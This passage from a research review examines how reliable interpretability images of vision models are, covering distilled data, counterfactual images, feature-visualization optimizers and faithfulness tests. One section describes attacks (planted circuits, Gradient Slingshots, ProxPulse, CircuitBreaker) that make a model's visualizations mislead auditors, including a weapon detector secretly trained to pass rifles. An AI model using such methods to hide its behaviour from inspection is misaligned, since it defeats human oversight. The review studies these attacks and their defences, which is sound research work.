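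The decline with supervised models may partly reflect too few optimization steps. The comparison allowed 1,000, whereas the original version of the method used 4,000, and larger networks might need more. The new networks also learned from detailed labels that the pretrained model assigned to the images, so a larger model's labels, as well as its images, could have helped or hurt. Parameter count can therefore affect distilled data in either direction, depending on how the network learned, but the results don't show which images people would find easier to recognize.

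### Dogs and backgrounds

Cazenavette and colleagues also looked for cases where distilled images reveal how a model behaves on photographs. They used Spawrious, a dataset designed to detect models that rely on backgrounds. In its training photographs, bulldogs appear in forests, corgis in deserts, dachshunds in mountains and labradors in snow. The test photographs change these pairings, putting bulldogs in mountains and corgis in forests. A classifier that uses snow to identify labradors will label a dachshund in snow as a labrador.

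With the full training set, a classifier on DINOv2 got 78.1% of the test photographs right, while one on MoCo-v3 got 35.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The distilled images fit these scores. Those from DINOv2 showed mostly recognizable, if abstract, dogs of the right breeds, but the researchers could make out little besides the backgrounds in those from MoCo-v3.

This is some of the better evidence that a distilled image can be faithful, because the test scores come from ordinary photographs and don't depend on how anyone interprets the distilled images. It also shows that an illegible region can be informative. If MoCo-v3's features contain little beyond the backgrounds that helps separate the breeds, a clear picture of a dog would misrepresent the classifier.

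However, the researchers already knew the accuracies when they interpreted the images. A stricter test would have people predict from the images alone which classifier will fail. It could include CLIP and EVA-02, which both scored about 50% and should be harder to predict. The failure is also visible without distillation, since classifiers trained on one random photograph per class had a similar gap (68.1% for DINOv2 and 31.8% for MoCo-v3). Spawrious was built around misleading backgrounds, so the low score already suggested the cause, and matching images to an expected weakness is easier than using them to find an unsuspected one.

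## Counterfactual images

A distilled image summarizes what sets a whole class apart, while a counterfactual explains one decision by showing a nearby input that would have changed it. Counterfactuals work well for tables of personal data, where people can read every change, such as a higher salary or one fewer loan. For a photograph, the nearest input that gets a different decision usually differs from the original only by faint noise. Researchers have therefore had to add to the definition to get images people can interpret.

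### The nearest input is usually an adversarial example

For a model $f$, an original input $x$ and a desired decision $y'$, the counterfactual is

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y',$$

where $d$ measures distance. An adversarial example meets this condition too, and it is much closer to the original than any picture in which, say, a dog has visibly turned into an ostrich.

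A linear model shows why. If $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and the score has to reach $s$, the smallest sufficient change is

$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) showed that a standard counterfactual method and two well-known attacks all give this change for linear models when their settings match. Suppose the score has to rise by 5 in the earlier linear example, which has a weight of 5 on one visible pattern and 0.1 on each of 10,000 invisible directions. The smallest change has length $5/\sqrt{125} \approx 0.45$, and the visible pattern again makes up only 20% of its squared length. Changing the visible pattern alone would also work and would give a clear counterfactual, but that change has length 1, so the requirement to find the nearest counterfactual rules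 it out.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proposed two formal differences between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. The first is that the model must get an adversarial example wrong, but its answer to a counterfactual may be right. For example, if someone erases part of a handwritten 6 and the model classifies it as a 5, the model may well be right, but if random dots around a 0 make the model classify it as a 5, it is wrong. The second is that a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard the two procedures as formally equivalent and argue that the difference lies in what the changes mean.

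How well a counterfactual image explains a model depends on whether a person finds the change plausible and can tell what it is, not on whether the model's answer is right. If a network calls a cow a camel after someone replaces the grass with sand, the answer is wrong, but the picture clearly shows that the network relies on the background.

### Borrowing the gradients of a robust model

One remedy is to explain an adversarially trained model, because following its gradients tends to change images in ways that people recognize. However, the explanation then applies only to that model.

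A method called DVCE uses the gradients of a robust model to help explain a standard one. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes how DVCE compares the two models' gradients and, if the angle between them exceeds a limit, aligns them by projecting onto a cone. If the gradients differ greatly, the image comes mainly from the robust model. The method therefore assumes that both models rely on much the same features, and Luu and colleagues object that the robust model can obscure what the target model contributes. In their tests, DVCE explained a Swin transformer with the help of a robust ResNet-50. It changed the transformer's decision for 83% of images when turning zebras into sorrel horses or the reverse, and for all images in two other pairs of classes. These rates don't indicate which model's features the images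 show.

Luu and colleagues' own method does not use the robust model. It uses a heatmap to find the region that matters most for the original label, then changes only that region by following the target model's gradient through Stable Diffusion, an image generator. These edits changed between 98% and 100% of the target model's decisions. However, the generator also receives the name of the desired class as text, so the cheetah spots added to a cougar could come from that text as well as from the target model.

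### Staying within what a diffusion model can generate

Many methods, including DiME, ACE and FastDiME, also require $x'$ to look like a real image. They enforce this with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing the noise step by step. Passing each change through this model removes much of the static.

Counterfactual image methods rely on the assumption that the nearest realistic image with a different decision will also be meaningful. Pawelczyk and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They compared a counterfactual method with an adversarial attack, both of which search for the smallest change to a generative model's latent code. They proved that the two objectives are identical when both use the same generator and every feature is free to change, even if the classifier is nonlinear.

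Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, likewise argue that a classifier can have accidental quirks among realistic images. They also question whether the nearest image is the best one. If a face is almost halfway between "smiling" and "serious", a clear change to the mouth explains more than a faint combination of unrelated pixels. They replace closeness with three criteria:

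- *Fidelity*: the change is plausible and follows the main ways in which the classifier's output varies.
- *Understandability*: only a few meaningful features change.
- *Sufficiency*: several different counterfactuals reveal the different features behind a decision.

The smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradient through a diffusion model, so small quirks in the classifier are less likely to trap the search. After each step, it restores the original pixels wherever little has changed. When it makes a second counterfactual, it blocks the changes it used in the first. For a classifier of blond hair, SCE found that either darkening the hair or altering features linked to sex could change the decision, which showed that the classifier was using those features as a shortcut. The method assumes that smoothing removes only quirks,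 not fine details that the classifier uses on photographs.

### Editing a named direction

Researchers can also choose a concept and change only that, rather than search for any change that alters the classifier's decision. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) gave a diffusion model a layer that predicts named attributes of a face, such as "smiling" or "young". A user switches an attribute on or off, and the model redraws the relevant part of the face. Adding smiles this way changed an external classifier's decision for 97.9% of faces, compared with 99.8% for L-DVCE, a version of DVCE that works on compressed images. The total pixel change was 31% smaller than with L-DVCE, and a face detector failed on 2.4% of the results rather than 3.8%.

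The new method largely suppresses combinations of attributes that are rare in its training data. When the researchers tried to add beards to female faces, the method changed the external classifier's decision for only 1.3% of faces, compared with 74.8% for L-DVCE. Oueslati and colleagues count this as respecting the data, but it could also hide how a classifier responds to bearded female faces. The "smiling" attribute also comes from the diffusion model, so a successful edit shows that the classifier labels the generator's smiles as smiles, but not which parts of a smile it uses.

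Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, edit a foundation model's representation directly. Their method, Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders (DiDAE), leaves the foundation model unchanged and uses it to turn a photograph into a list of numbers $z$. A dictionary supplies directions $v_k$ in this space, and $c_k$ measures how strongly direction $k$ is present. The edit is one addition,

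$$z' = z + (c_k' - c_k)\, v_k,$$

where $c_k'$ is the highest or lowest value of $c_k$ among a set of validation images. A diffusion model then draws an image from $z'$. It also reuses a code it recovered from the original photograph, which carries details such as pose and layout that $z$ leaves open.

DiDAE calculates no gradients when it makes a counterfactual, so it avoids the noise that gradients tend to produce. On one simple dataset, it made about 48 counterfactuals per second, compared with 0.02 for SCE. The method depends on the dictionary's directions corresponding to concepts people can recognize, and on the diffusion model drawing the intended change and little else. Its counterfactuals are not strictly optimized inputs, because DiDAE makes a fixed edit and only then checks whether the classifier's decision has changed.

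### A freight car classifier and its rail tracks

Bender and colleagues applied DiDAE to a classifier that uses DINOv3 features to tell freight cars from passenger cars. They trained the classifier on ordinary ImageNet photographs without planting a shortcut. For the edits, they used a public sparse autoencoder with 6,144 directions that other researchers had trained on CLIP.

Natural exemplars were little help here. The direction that dominates these photographs stands for "trains", which both classes have in common. DiDAE instead looks for directions that change the decision, in four steps:

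1. It fits a simple linear imitation of the classifier that uses as few of the dictionary's directions as possible. These become the candidates.
2. For each photograph and candidate, it calculates whether the edit would change the imitation's decision, and discards the edits that wouldn't.
3. It draws the remaining edits as images and shows them to the real classifier.
4. It counts an edit only if the real decision changes and CLIP confirms that the intended direction moved the right way.

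A direction labelled "bin", which changes the body of the car, came first in the resulting ranking. Rail tracks came second, with 40 confirmed changes of decision, and graffiti third. Earlier work had reported that ImageNet classifiers use graffiti to recognize freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding. The images also showed that the automatic label "tracks" was imprecise. The direction represents a central view down a receding track, often with no car, and the classifier classed these empty tracks as freight cars.

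One of the researchers marked the direction as irrelevant to the task. They then retrained the classifier on edited images with the original labels, so that it would learn to ignore the tracks. Its accuracy, averaged over freight and passenger cars with and without tracks, rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

This evidence is weaker than it may appear. The original classifier misclassified only one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting that one freight car would raise the average by about 0.9 points, more than the entire improvement. The shortcut evidently does little harm on ordinary photographs, where a car is usually visible. The classifier also has only two possible answers, so it must choose one even for an empty track. The edits often redrew the whole scene, so something other than the tracks could have changed some of the decisions.

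A test with a known answer is more convincing. Bender and colleagues trained another DINOv3 classifier on photographs in which fireboats always had a water jet and lifeboats never did. DiDAE ranked the water jet first, with 92 confirmed changes. The imitation alone had also rated a direction labelled "hertfordshire" highly, predicting 309 changes, but the real classifier confirmed only 4.

### Testing changes on a second classifier

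To compare methods without human viewers, Bender and colleagues use the *non-adversarial flip rate*. They train a second classifier, $f_{\text{sur}}$, to imitate the first one from different starting weights. The score is the share of original images for which the counterfactual $\tilde{x}_i$ gets the desired decision $y_i'$ from both:

$$\text{NAFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(\tilde{x}_i) = y_i'\big]\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[f_{\text{sur}}(\tilde{x}_i) = y_i'\big].$$

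Static that exploits the quirks of one set of weights should fail to change the second classifier's decision.

The 2025 study tested which parts of SCE matter using a related measure, the share of successful changes that carry over to the second classifier. On Square, a synthetic dataset of small squares on plain backgrounds, the full method changed every decision, and 96% of the changes carried over. Without the diffusion model, it changed 49% of decisions, and 41% of those changes carried over. Without the smoother copy, it changed only 2% of decisions, so the diffusion model alone was not enough.

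The 2026 study compared six methods on three datasets: Square, faces sorted by hair colour, and tissue samples sorted by whether they contain a tumour. Each classifier had learned from data with a misleading cue, which was the background in Square, the person's sex in the faces and the hospital in the tissue samples. DAE is an older method that edits a representation along only one direction per classifier.

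| Method | Square | Hair colour | Tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 0.0% | 53.6% | 41.8% |
| DiME | 8.0% | 19.5% | 49.5% |
| ACE | 1.2% | 25.0% | 19.0% |
| FastDiME | 6.9% | 8.4% | 34.6% |
| SCE | 92.1% | 96.5% | 43.0% |
| DiDAE | 81.9% | 58.9% | 58.3% |

SCE has the highest score in the table, 96.5%, but many of its images contain masks and textures that don't belong on a face. Bender and colleagues warn that the measure can't detect a meaningless pattern that fools both classifiers. The measure can also give a clear edit a low score. The hair colour classifier relied on both hair and sex, so when DiDAE changed only one of them, the other still favoured the original decision, and the result was close to chance.

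They therefore give more weight to *gain*, the share of a classifier's remaining error that disappears after retraining on the counterfactuals. DiDAE had a higher gain than SCE on hair colour (35.5% against 23.4%) and a lower one on Square (77.0% against 90.6%). They favour gain because they reason that a meaningless change teaches the classifier nothing. This is doubtful, because adversarial training also works by retraining a network on meaningless changes with the correct labels. DiME's results on Square add to the doubt, since its gain was 69.1% although only 8.0% of its counterfactuals passed the test with two classifiers. The 2025 study had reported a gain of 9.3% for DiME on Square, so the measure also seems to depend heavily on the setup.

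Counterfactuals can still be useful for repairing models. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found that retraining on counterfactuals was the most consistently effective of the correction methods they compared, though Bender had helped develop that method. This result doesn't show that people can understand the counterfactuals. Bender and colleagues list a blinded study with human viewers as future work.

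### No comparison across levels of capability

No published study appears to compare how legible counterfactuals are, in any of the four senses, across models of different capability. Two studies each applied one method to two models, and neither suggests a trend.

The 2025 study compared counterfactual explanations of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with about seven times as many parameters, both trained to detect smiles in photographs with a misleading copyright tag. The share of decisions changed, multiplied by the share of changes that carried over, gives a rough non-adversarial flip rate. With SCE, this rate was 94% for the ResNet and 42% for the transformer. With ACE, it was 19% for the ResNet and 32% for the transformer, and with DiME and FastDiME it hardly differed between the two. The direction of the difference therefore depends on the method, and the models differ in architecture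 as well as size.

Luu and colleagues made counterfactual images for VGG-16 and ResNet-50. ResNet-50 is more accurate on ImageNet but has about a fifth as many parameters. Almost all the counterfactuals succeeded for both networks. The total pixel change for ResNet-50 was about 15% larger for two pairs of classes and 2.4 times as large for zebras and sorrel horses. This agrees with Linsley and colleagues' finding that more accurate networks need larger perturbations. But the heatmaps that limited the edits came from different layers in the two networks, which could also affect the size of the change, and a larger change isn't necessarily easier to recognize.

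Counterfactual images therefore provide no direct evidence on whether optimized inputs become more or less meaningful as models grow more capable. The clear pictures from the DINOv3 classifier are not such evidence either, because DiDAE's diffusion model would produce realistic scenes for a much weaker classifier too.

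## How much of a clear picture comes from the optimizer

Image priors much simpler than a diffusion model may also account for a good deal of a picture's clarity. The most direct way to measure their contribution is to change the optimizer while keeping the network fixed, then compare the resulting pictures.

### Random shifts and smoother steps

The best-known recipe for feature visualization comes from *Feature Visualization*. Before calculating the gradient at each step, a program shifts the image at random by up to 16 pixels, enlarges or shrinks it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. The finished image therefore has to activate the unit in many slightly different positions.

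A linear unit shows why this suppresses noise. Averaged over many shifts, the unit behaves as if its weights were the average of many shifted copies. If all shifts from 16 pixels left to 16 pixels right are equally likely, there are 33 positions. A pattern of weights that alternates from one pixel to the next almost cancels out and keeps only 1/33, or 3%, of its strength. A pattern that repeats every 100 pixels keeps 83%. The search then has little to gain from fine patterns, although the unit's weights haven't changed.

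The recipe also changes the search's coordinates. In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together, as do neighbouring pixels. Olah and colleagues removed the typical correlation between colours and described the image as a sum of waves, scaled so that coarse and fine waves start with equal energy. This step, called *preconditioning*, makes broad changes fast and fine changes slow, but it doesn't change which image has the highest score.

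Preconditioning can still change the picture substantially. In the earlier linear example, the visible pattern made up 20% of the best input's squared length, and 10,000 fine directions made up the rest. If the coordinates for the fine directions are ten times smaller, each step along them is a hundred times shorter. After one step from a blank image, the visible pattern then makes up 99.96% of the squared length. With a penalty on squared length, a search that ran long enough would still reach the same best input as before, with the visible pattern at 20%.

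Real searches rarely run that long. Olah and colleagues stopped after 2,560 steps and found that the score kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially. They could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also leads it to a different result. A clear visualization may therefore depend partly on when the researchers stopped the search.

### MACO and the spectrum of a photograph

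The recipe works for older networks such as VGG but often fails for newer ones. To find out why, *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) used it to make ten visualizations of every ImageNet class from a vision transformer. On average, these images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. The paper did not find this excess in VGG or in LeNet, a small digit classifier.

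This looks like direct evidence that newer networks produce noisier optimized inputs when the optimizer stays the same. Parameter count alone can't explain the extra noise, because LeNet has about 60,000 parameters and VGG more than 130 million. Fel and colleagues suspect that the recipe's boost for low frequencies stops working in very deep networks. They got much more natural pictures from the same transformer by changing only the optimizer.

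Their method, MACO, describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude $r$, which says how strong it is, and a phase $\varphi$, which says where its crests lie. People recognize objects mainly from the phases. MACO therefore fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[S\big(f(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})))\big)\Big].$$

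Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels, and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise. The image can't contain more fine detail than an average photograph, however large the gradient toward more detail is.

Fel and colleagues tested the images on six other classifiers, which recognized between 48% and 84% of the transformer's MACO images, compared with 25% to 62% of those made with the older method. But FlexiViT, another transformer, responded more strongly to less natural images. The full method raised its class score to 5.1. The score reached 8.2 without the random crops and 11.7 without the noise as well, as the images moved further from real photographs.

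A natural spectrum also doesn't guarantee that the natural-looking part of the image produces the response. Suppose that a MACO-like method fixes the size of every component in the linear example at its value in an ordinary photograph but lets the search choose the signs, which play the role of phases. The visible pattern makes up three quarters of the squared length, so the picture looks clean, but this pattern contributes only about 4.3 to the score. The fine directions, which people can't see, contribute 5.0, more than half of the total, because the search gives each of them the most favourable sign. In a photograph, their contributions nearly cancel out.

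Fel and colleagues tested whether the pictures are useful to people with a task from *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Participants see two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and predict which copy activates a unit more. In the 2021 experiment, people were right 68% of the time with feature visualizations from the older method, 60% without any, and 66% to 67% with alternatives such as photographs from the dataset.

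Fel and colleagues tested 174 people on output units of VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. MACO helped significantly more than the older method, which had no significant advantage over showing no visualization. Participants found the transformer harder to predict than the other two networks, which did not differ significantly. This comparison pooled all the conditions, including the one without visualizations, so the transformer's trials may have been harder for reasons unrelated to the pictures.

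They also point out that a visualization may need to depart from the spectrum of photographs to reveal that a network relies on something odd. In that case, MACO would hide the feature an auditor is looking for.

*VITAL* (2025) goes further in the same direction by steering the search so that the image's activations are distributed like those of real images. In its experiments, the target network classified these images more accurately than MACO's. CLIP also classified them much more accurately than images from any of the older methods, and they were easier to interpret in two user studies. But the more a method copies from real images, the more its pictures may show what those images have in common rather than what the unit detects.

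*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* makes the split between model and prior explicit. It looks for a distribution of images that stays as close as possible to natural images while reflecting a feature's activation. In the standard solution to this kind of problem,

$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{nat}}(x)\, e^{\beta f(x)},$$

Here $p_{\text{nat}}$ is the distribution of natural images, $f$ is the activation, and $\beta$ sets the weight on the activation. With $\beta = 0$, the result is an ordinary photograph that shows nothing about the network. The network's contribution is whatever changes as $\beta$ rises, so a fair display would put the optimized images next to images made with $\beta = 0$. Nobody knows $p_{\text{nat}}$ exactly, and any approximation adds its own prior.

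### An image in layers

Direct Ascent Synthesis provides the most striking contrast between optimizers. Fort and Whitaker write the image as

$$I = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big),$$

where $P_r$ is a layer of $r$ by $r$ pixels, from 1 by 1 up to 224 by 224. The method enlarges every layer to full size, adds them up and squeezes the result into the range of valid pixel values. It adjusts all the layers at once to make the image match a caption according to CLIP.

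The layers can still produce static, because the largest one can produce any image by itself, but they change how fast different kinds of detail grow. The 1 by 1 layer controls all 50,176 pixels together. If the gradient favours making every pixel slightly brighter, the contributions from all the pixels add up in this layer, and the whole image brightens about 50,000 times faster than it would if each pixel moved separately. A pattern that alternates between neighbouring pixels gets almost none of this speedup. This is preconditioning again, and the search stops after only 100 steps.

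Fort and Whitaker compare three images in an ablation. Adjusting pixels directly gave the usual adversarial noise. Averaging over several CLIP models and many shifted, noisy copies of the image gave some structure but no coherent scene. Adding the layers produced a natural-looking picture. They report that the layers and the copies work only together. The evidence is visual, since they did not ask other people to identify the images.

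They also found that the power spectrum of a generated image fell with the square of the frequency, as it does in natural photographs, and they take this as a sign that the layers lead the search to realistic images. This is weak evidence, because an image with natural magnitudes and random phases has the same spectrum but shows nothing recognizable. The layers also favour coarse detail, so they would tend to produce a falling spectrum for many scores.

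They combined three ViT-B/32 versions of CLIP to make most of the images, although a single model was enough. But some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing images, "without any obvious reason why". Until someone explains this, a bad picture from one model and a good picture from another may be weak evidence of which model has clearer concepts.

### What the model contributed

Fort and Whitaker conclude that classifiers and similar models contain rich knowledge of how the world looks, and that noise appears because the usual search ignores the structure of natural images. If they are right, better optimizers can fix the noisy pictures from large models, and the noise is not evidence that the models have learned something alien.

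The layers contain no information about volcanoes or street scenes, so the content of the pictures must come from CLIP. This is an advantage over a diffusion model, which can draw a volcano without help from the network under study. CLIP reduces an image to 512 numbers, and Fort and Whitaker could still rebuild a picture's main objects, colours and layout from these numbers alone.

An obvious objection is that the realism comes from the prior. CLIP gives both the static and the volcano a high score, and the optimizer determines which one people see. Fort and Whitaker accept that both kinds of image match the caption. The static therefore shows something true about which inputs CLIP accepts, and isn't just an artifact of the search. It is useful for studying how CLIP can be attacked, though the picture reveals more about what CLIP has learned about volcanoes.

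Fort and Whitaker also adjusted the score. Without a correction, the search tended to write the caption's words into the image, so they lowered the score of images that matched the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". For their gallery, they also rewarded images that matched terms such as "volumetric lighting". Because CLIP does respond to written words, the first change made the pictures cleaner but left out something that raises CLIP's score.

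The best evidence that the optimizer matters is its similar effect in unrelated settings. When pixels replaced layers, distilled images filled with high-frequency patterns, and a simple smoothness penalty made metamers somewhat easier to recognize. With the same weights, the result can range from static to a recognizable scene depending on the optimizer. No study has found as large a difference between models of different capability under one optimizer.

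Using the same optimizer for every model could still make the comparison unfair, because its settings may suit one model better than the others. A better comparison would try a range of priors on each model and measure both how legible the images are and how strongly the model responds to them. If larger models needed a stronger prior to reach the same legibility, that would be evidence of a real change in the models.

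### Following a picture through the network

A picture that people can recognize may still be unfaithful. Geirhos and colleagues tested for this without human participants. They made feature visualizations for an unaltered Inception-V1's output units, whose meanings are known, and found that visualizations and photographs take largely different paths through the network.

For every layer, they calculated the rank correlation $s$ between the activations of two images, and rescaled it as

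$$\frac{s(\text{visualization, photo of its class}) - s(\text{photos of different classes})}{s(\text{photos of one class}) - s(\text{photos of different classes})}.$$

A value of 1 means a cat visualization resembles a cat photograph as much as two cat photographs resemble each other. A value of 0 means it resembles a cat photograph no more than an aeroplane photograph does. The values were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

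We should expect some difference in early layers, which respond to edges and colours, because a visualization can show a cat in unusual colours. Photographs of one class also tend to share backgrounds, which a good visualization may rightly leave out. But the mismatch extended to middle layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, where backgrounds seem a less convincing explanation. The result fits the linear example with MACO, in which a picture that looks like a photograph gets much of its score in a way that no photograph does.

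Geirhos and colleagues recommend the test for every new method, but they regard it as necessary rather than sufficient, since a visualization can pass it and still mislead. The test would be well suited to comparing models because it takes few resources and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. However, the published result covers one optimizer and one network from 2014, so it doesn't show whether visualizations become more or less faithful as networks grow more capable.

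### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about how much a visualization can guarantee. A model with two pixels, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1, conveys the idea. Take the functions

$$f(a,b) = 0.9a + 0.1b \quad\text{and}\quad g(a,b) = 0.1a + 0.9b.$$

Both $f$ and $g$ are lowest, at 0, when the two pixels are black, and highest, at 1, when they are white, so their visualizations are identical. Yet for an input with only the first pixel white, $f$ gives 0.9 and $g$ gives 0.1.

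In the general version, a user sees the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activation values, and applies a rule to predict the activation for any other input. Someone who always guesses the midpoint of the two values will never be wrong by more than half the difference between them. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks, even if the user knows that the network was trained to minimize its errors. For any rule and any visualization, there is another network with the same visualization on which the rule does no better than guessing the midpoint.

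This holds for functions in general because two functions can have the same highest and lowest points while one is near its maximum almost everywhere and the other is near its minimum almost everywhere. Any single guess about the value at a new input is therefore wrong by about half the range for at least one of them. A second theorem shows that the user can't even be sure whether a new input's value is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees require strong assumptions, such as the function being constant or a straight line with a single input variable.

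The theorem shows that a badly behaved network exists for every rule, not that training is likely to produce one, so it does not prove that feature visualizations are uninformative. It requires accurate predictions on all possible inputs, including static, although most users care about photographs. It also assumes the user sees one image at each extreme, while people usually see several, often with natural exemplars. The 2021 experiment, in which visualizations raised accuracy from 60% to 68%, is compatible with the theorem because a method can help on average without offering any guarantee.

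For linear models, the result depends on how the inputs are limited. If each pixel can range from 0 to 1, the best image shows only the signs of the weights, as in the two-pixel example. If the whole image instead has a fixed length as a vector, the best image is a scaled copy of the weights, and together with the two activation values it determines the model completely. No such simple remedy exists for deep networks. The theorem does not involve a network's size or accuracy, so it implies no trend with capability.

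### Planting a false picture

The circuit with which Geirhos and colleagues planted a doughnut in place of feathers has six units. $F$ detects feathers, $D$ detects doughnuts, and $E$ is a small classifier that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for visualizations. The other three calculate

$$B = \text{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \text{ReLU}(F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and $k$ is very large. For a photograph, $B$ is 0 and $A$ equals the feather signal. During feature visualization, $C$ is 0 and $A$ equals the doughnut signal. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time, since an image that starts as noise never looks much like a photograph to it. With a small change to the circuit, the visualization could be any picture, including the Mona Lisa.

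An inspector could find these extra parts by looking at the architecture. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, left the architecture alone and retrained the weights. They chose a target image $q^t$ and reshaped the unit's activation along the route from the usual starting noise to that target, so that it followed

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert q^t - q\rVert^2 + C,$$

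where $q$ is the current image and $\gamma$ and $C$ are constants. The gradient of this function points straight at the target. Each step of size $\epsilon$ multiplies the remaining distance by $1-\epsilon\gamma$, so with $\epsilon\gamma = 0.1$, less than 1% of the distance is left after 44 steps. A second term in the training loss keeps the activations for real images close to their old values. The proof covers only plain gradient ascent, but in experiments the attack also worked to some degree when the optimizer used random transformations.

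Their main example is a weapon detector built on CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer. They trained it to classify assault rifles as harmless. In the original model, the visualization of the "assault rifle" feature showed a rifle, which could have alerted an auditor. After the attack, the visualization resembled a penguin, and its CLIP similarity to the target photograph rose from 0.60 to 0.88. The feature still separated rifles from other images perfectly, and accuracy on other weapons fell only from 99.3% to 98.0%.

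About 91 of the 100 photographs that most activated the feature were the same before and after the attack, and none of them showed a penguin. An auditor who looked at both the photographs and the visualization would have had good reason to suspect deception.

In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026) tried to rule out this option by changing the visualizations and the natural exemplars together. Their attack, ProxPulse, retrains a network so that all the units in a layer respond strongly to a small region around one or two chosen images. Most of the layer's visualizations then look alike, and its natural exemplars change too. The attack reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on networks from AlexNet to ResNet-152.

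In some cases, though, the attack seems to have changed what the units do. Nanfack and colleagues' 2024 version of the paper compares each unit's ranking of photographs before and after the attack. In one AlexNet layer, the average rank correlation was 0.75, which means much of the old behaviour survived. It was −0.28 in another AlexNet layer and −0.38 in a layer of ResNet-50. If a unit now responds most strongly to quite different photographs, its new visualization may correctly describe the changed unit. Bareeva and colleagues raise a similar concern, because ProxPulse protects the network's final outputs but not its internal activations.

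Nanfack and colleagues also found a partial defence. They identified the *circuit* behind a unit, the connections in earlier layers that matter most to it, and removed the rest. When they kept 30% of the parameters, the original visualization of one attacked unit reappeared. They then built a second attack, CircuitBreaker, that changes which connections appear important while largely preserving the unit's behaviour. It reduced the correlation between the old and new importance rankings from nearly perfect to about 0.6.

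### Manipulation and model size

Bareeva and colleagues ran the only controlled test of whether larger networks are easier to manipulate. They trained 16 VGG networks, with four depths and four widths, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They then tried to make the visualization of each network's "cat" unit look like a goldfish. The table averages the results over the four depths. The distance measures how different the visualization looks from the goldfish, with 0 for a perfect copy.

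| Width of the network | Distance from the goldfish | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ×8 | 0.12 | 41.1 |
| ×16 | 0.06 | 20.2 |
| ×32 | 0.04 | 6.0 |
| ×64 | 0.03 | 3.1 |

Larger networks were clearly easier to manipulate. In the narrowest ones, the attack ruined the classifier, which would have made the tampering obvious. The widest ones reproduced the goldfish almost perfectly and lost little accuracy. Greater depth also reduced the damage, though less consistently. Bareeva and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity, which lets a network with more parameters memorize the target without disturbing how it processes photographs.

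This result is about parameter count on very small images, with an optimizer that used no random transformations. The attack was less precise on ImageNet networks with a standard optimizer. In ResNet-50, a visualization meant to show a Dalmatian with a tennis ball had the right fur, eyes and green colour but not the right composition, and the attack lowered accuracy by one point. In the vision transformer ViT-L/32, the layout matched the target better than the details did. Larger images and random transformations evidently make the task harder, so a larger network doesn't always allow a better forgery.

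ProxPulse appears to show a similar pattern. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points for AlexNet, 0.7 for ResNet-50, 0.4 for DenseNet-201 and only 0.01 for ResNet-152. But size can't explain the difference between AlexNet and ResNet-152, because both have about 60 million parameters. Nanfack and colleagues also attacked layers at different depths and used different target images, either of which could matter more than the choice of network.

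On present evidence, extra parameters make a planted picture easier to hide when everything else stays the same, but nobody has shown that this holds for foundation models of different sizes. An attacker also has to exploit the spare capacity. Ordinary training rewards a network for its answers on real images and doesn't steer its visualizations towards a planted picture such as a goldfish, so a large network that nobody has tampered with won't necessarily have less faithful visualizations than a small one.

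## What adversarial training changes

Researchers can make a picture clearer by changing the optimizer or by changing how they train the network. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 produced feature visualizations that helped people more, and metamers that people recognized more often, than the standard version did. These results don't show why this training helps, whether it also works for foundation models, or whether the clearer pictures reveal anything about the ordinary models that most people use.

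### Two nested loops

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average error $\ell$ on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low error even after the worst small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

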